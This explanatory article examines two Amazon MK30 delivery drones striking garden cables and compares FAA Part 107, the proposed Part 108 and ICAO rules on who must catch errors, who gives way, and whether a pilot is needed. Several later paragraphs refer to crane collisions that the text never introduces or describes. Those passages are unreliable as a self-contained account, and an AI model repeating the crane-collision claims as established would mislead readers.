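On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone clipped an internet cable as it climbed after a delivery to a back garden in Waco, Texas. It made a contingency landing with damaged propellers. Amazon reported the accident to the FAA, which began an investigation. The NTSB called it a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

A year and two days later, an MK30 delivered a package in Huntington Woods, near Detroit, and hit a fibre-optic cable as it climbed away. This time the drone lost a propeller, came down on the roof of a neighbour's garage or shed and caught in power lines. The power company had to cut electricity to the house briefly to remove the drone, according to The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable and crashed*. Nobody was hurt. Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*,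 reported that the FAA had opened an investigation, and Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reported that the NTSB was also investigating.

Neither agency had published a cause by early December 2026, and the reports don't establish what a remote pilot could see in either case. A drone that has just dropped a parcel from 13 feet would probably take only seconds to climb into a cable over the garden. To stop the climb, a supervisor would have needed a good upward view and to be watching that drone, out of all those in the air, at that moment. The customer could have seen the cable but had no way to stop the drone.

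Somebody could have caught these errors earlier by checking each garden for overhead lines before approving it, or by comparing the drone's path down with its path up. A drone that came down safely should also have missed the cable on the way up if it followed exactly the same line, unless the wind moved the drone or the cable. The similarity of the two accidents is more troubling than either accident alone. Engineers who study past failures are supposed to prevent repeats over this kind of interval, but a year later the same type of drone was still hitting cables on the same part of its flight.

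In September 2026, DroneXL counted seven incidents for Amazon, two parachute landings for Zipline and none on record for Wing, though it had not finished searching for Wing's. Zipline and Wing had together made more than two million deliveries worldwide by late 2025, while Amazon had not updated its total since it passed 100 deliveries in 2023. Amazon probably has the highest incident rate of the three, but companies and agencies may not have reported incidents in the same way. Zipline and Wing also lower their parcels on a tether, in Zipline's case from 300 feet, which keeps the drone well above garden cables and may have prevented more accidents than any supervisor could.

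### Who is responsible under each rule

Part 107, which dates from 2016, relies on a person who can see the drone to notice when it goes wrong. The pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. Part 107 covers drones of up to 55 pounds, so it doesn't cover the 83-pound MK30.

The FAA proposed Part 108 on 7 August 2025 to replace what DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, calls a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" for flight beyond visual line of sight. The rule would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds that carry no people. That weight limit is higher than the one in Part 107, according to AirData, a company that sells flight-data software. The operating company would be responsible for its drones, and would appoint an operations supervisor to answer for all its flights and flight coordinators to monitor them and intervene.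 Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, takes a more traditional approach, keeping a remote pilot responsible for each flight. Its standards for remotely piloted aircraft, in Part IV of Annex 6 to its founding convention, became applicable on 26 November 2026. They apply to international flights, so they don't cover parcel deliveries within Waco. ICAO treats aircraft that allow no pilot intervention as a separate category.

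| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Who is responsible | Who should catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 107 | In force | The remote pilot, for one drone | The pilot or an observer, by watching it |
| Part 107 waivers | In force for named companies | The remote pilot, for up to 100 drones, and a named person at the company | Observers for other aircraft; alerts and automatic actions for the drone's own faults |
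| Part 135 exemptions | In force for named companies | The air carrier and its pilot in command | Onboard systems, with a remote pilot overseeing them |
| Part 108 | Proposed; final text unpublished | The company, through its supervisor and coordinators | Automation and company procedures |
| ICAO Annex 6, Part IV | Applicable to international flights | The remote pilot in command | The remote pilot, while the data link works |

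None of these arrangements deals very well with the crane. The Part 107 pilot would probably have seen it, but could not have run a delivery service with a range of several miles. An ICAO remote pilot would have needed a camera or a warning to know it was there. Part 108 leaves the task of finding obstacles to the company's procedures, which could have detected the crane. But Amazon already had such a procedure, and the crane went up between two scans. The rule's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the FAA can judge these procedures before an accident.

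Part 108 is also late. Congress required the FAA to publish the proposal by September 2024 and to issue the final rule within 16 months of publication. The FAA missed the first deadline by almost a year. It also missed an earlier deadline for the final rule, 1 February 2026, set by an executive order (DroneXL, 2026). The FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory office on 10 July, but its contents were not public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The rule was still there on 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may therefore differ from the proposal on any of these points.

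### Who gives way

The proposal's most contested provision would in some circumstances require a crewed aircraft to give way to a delivery drone if the crewed aircraft does not broadcast its position electronically. The requirement would not apply near airports and heliports, in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or over the most densely populated areas. DroneXL argues that elsewhere it would reverse a fundamental rule of the air.

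The practical objection is that a pilot can't give way to a drone they don't see. If a pilot can pick out a drone once it spans a fifth of a degree, less than half the width of the full moon, they would see one 1.5 metres across at about 430 metres. At a closing speed of 190 miles per hour, the two would meet five seconds later. FAA guidance for pilots allows 12.5 seconds to recognise a collision course and get out of the way.

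Under the current waivers, electronics would not help the pilot much. The drones must carry a receiver for ADS-B, the position signals that many crewed aircraft broadcast, but must not transmit ADS-B signals. If Part 108 keeps this arrangement, the drone could detect an aircraft that broadcasts, but the aircraft's pilot would get no such signal from the drone and would have the duty to avoid it despite having less information.

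The case for the FAA's proposal is that software can use a position broadcast to detect an aircraft miles away and move the drone early, which is far more reliable than having two parties look for each other. A pilot who fits the equipment keeps the right of way. That rule is reasonable for most aircraft, but it works poorly for an old aeroplane without an electrical system, or when a transmitter fails without the pilot knowing. Even when the crewed aircraft has the legal duty to give way, a drone can still avoid it if the drone's own sensors can find it.

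The FAA reopened the comment period after "diverse feedback on key technical and safety issues", according to NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation. Ryan adds that when the FAA reopened it in January 2026, it asked specifically about right of way and electronic broadcasts. The GAO later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

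### Whether anyone still needs to be the pilot

Pilots' unions such as the Air Line Pilots Association have long argued that drones sharing the sky with airliners need trained and qualified pilots. A licensed pilot has a personal duty to the regulator, can lose the licence, and can refuse to fly. A flight coordinator, as an employee, may find it harder to delay every delivery in a city because one drone has stopped transmitting. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents mostly private pilots, cited the crane collisions when it urged caution over Part 108. It wrote that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes suggested that "a systemic problem exists that must be examined and addressed".

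Operators can accept most of that and draw the opposite conclusion. A systemic problem needs a company-wide solution, and a pilot assigned to each drone could probably not have prevented most of the MK30's accidents. The motors stopped less than four seconds before impact, there was no warning on a map before the first crane collision, and the cables were just overhead. Wing responds to the workload question by saying that its aircraft don't need a person for each flight, so its pilots can watch the whole system.

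Adding a person can even cause an accident. In Britain, a Phoenix Wings Orca was on its sixth flight in a row, with a remote pilot and a safety pilot who was there to catch errors. The safety pilot had a separate hand controller, which was still set to "disarm". When the drone came within range and linked to that controller, the motors lost power, the emergency parachute was disabled and the drone fell from 60 metres. The AAIB (2025), Britain's air accident investigator, identified a software bug combined with a loss of synchronisation between the two pilots.

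The operators' argument is good for individual flights, but it leaves out the second crane collision. There was plenty of time to prevent that one, and doing so required a person or software with the authority to stop departures on weak evidence, not skill at flying. A certificate alone would not give a supervisor that authority, and a coordinator without one could have it if the company's procedures clearly granted it and managers did not punish false alarms. The FAA could require companies to close a route automatically when a drone disappears on it, and to record how long each closure lasted and who lifted it.

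A company delivering across a border would still need a remote pilot under the ICAO standards, or special permission from the countries involved. It might then have to run the same aircraft under two systems, with a pilot responsible for each cross-border flight and a flight coordinator watching the domestic ones.
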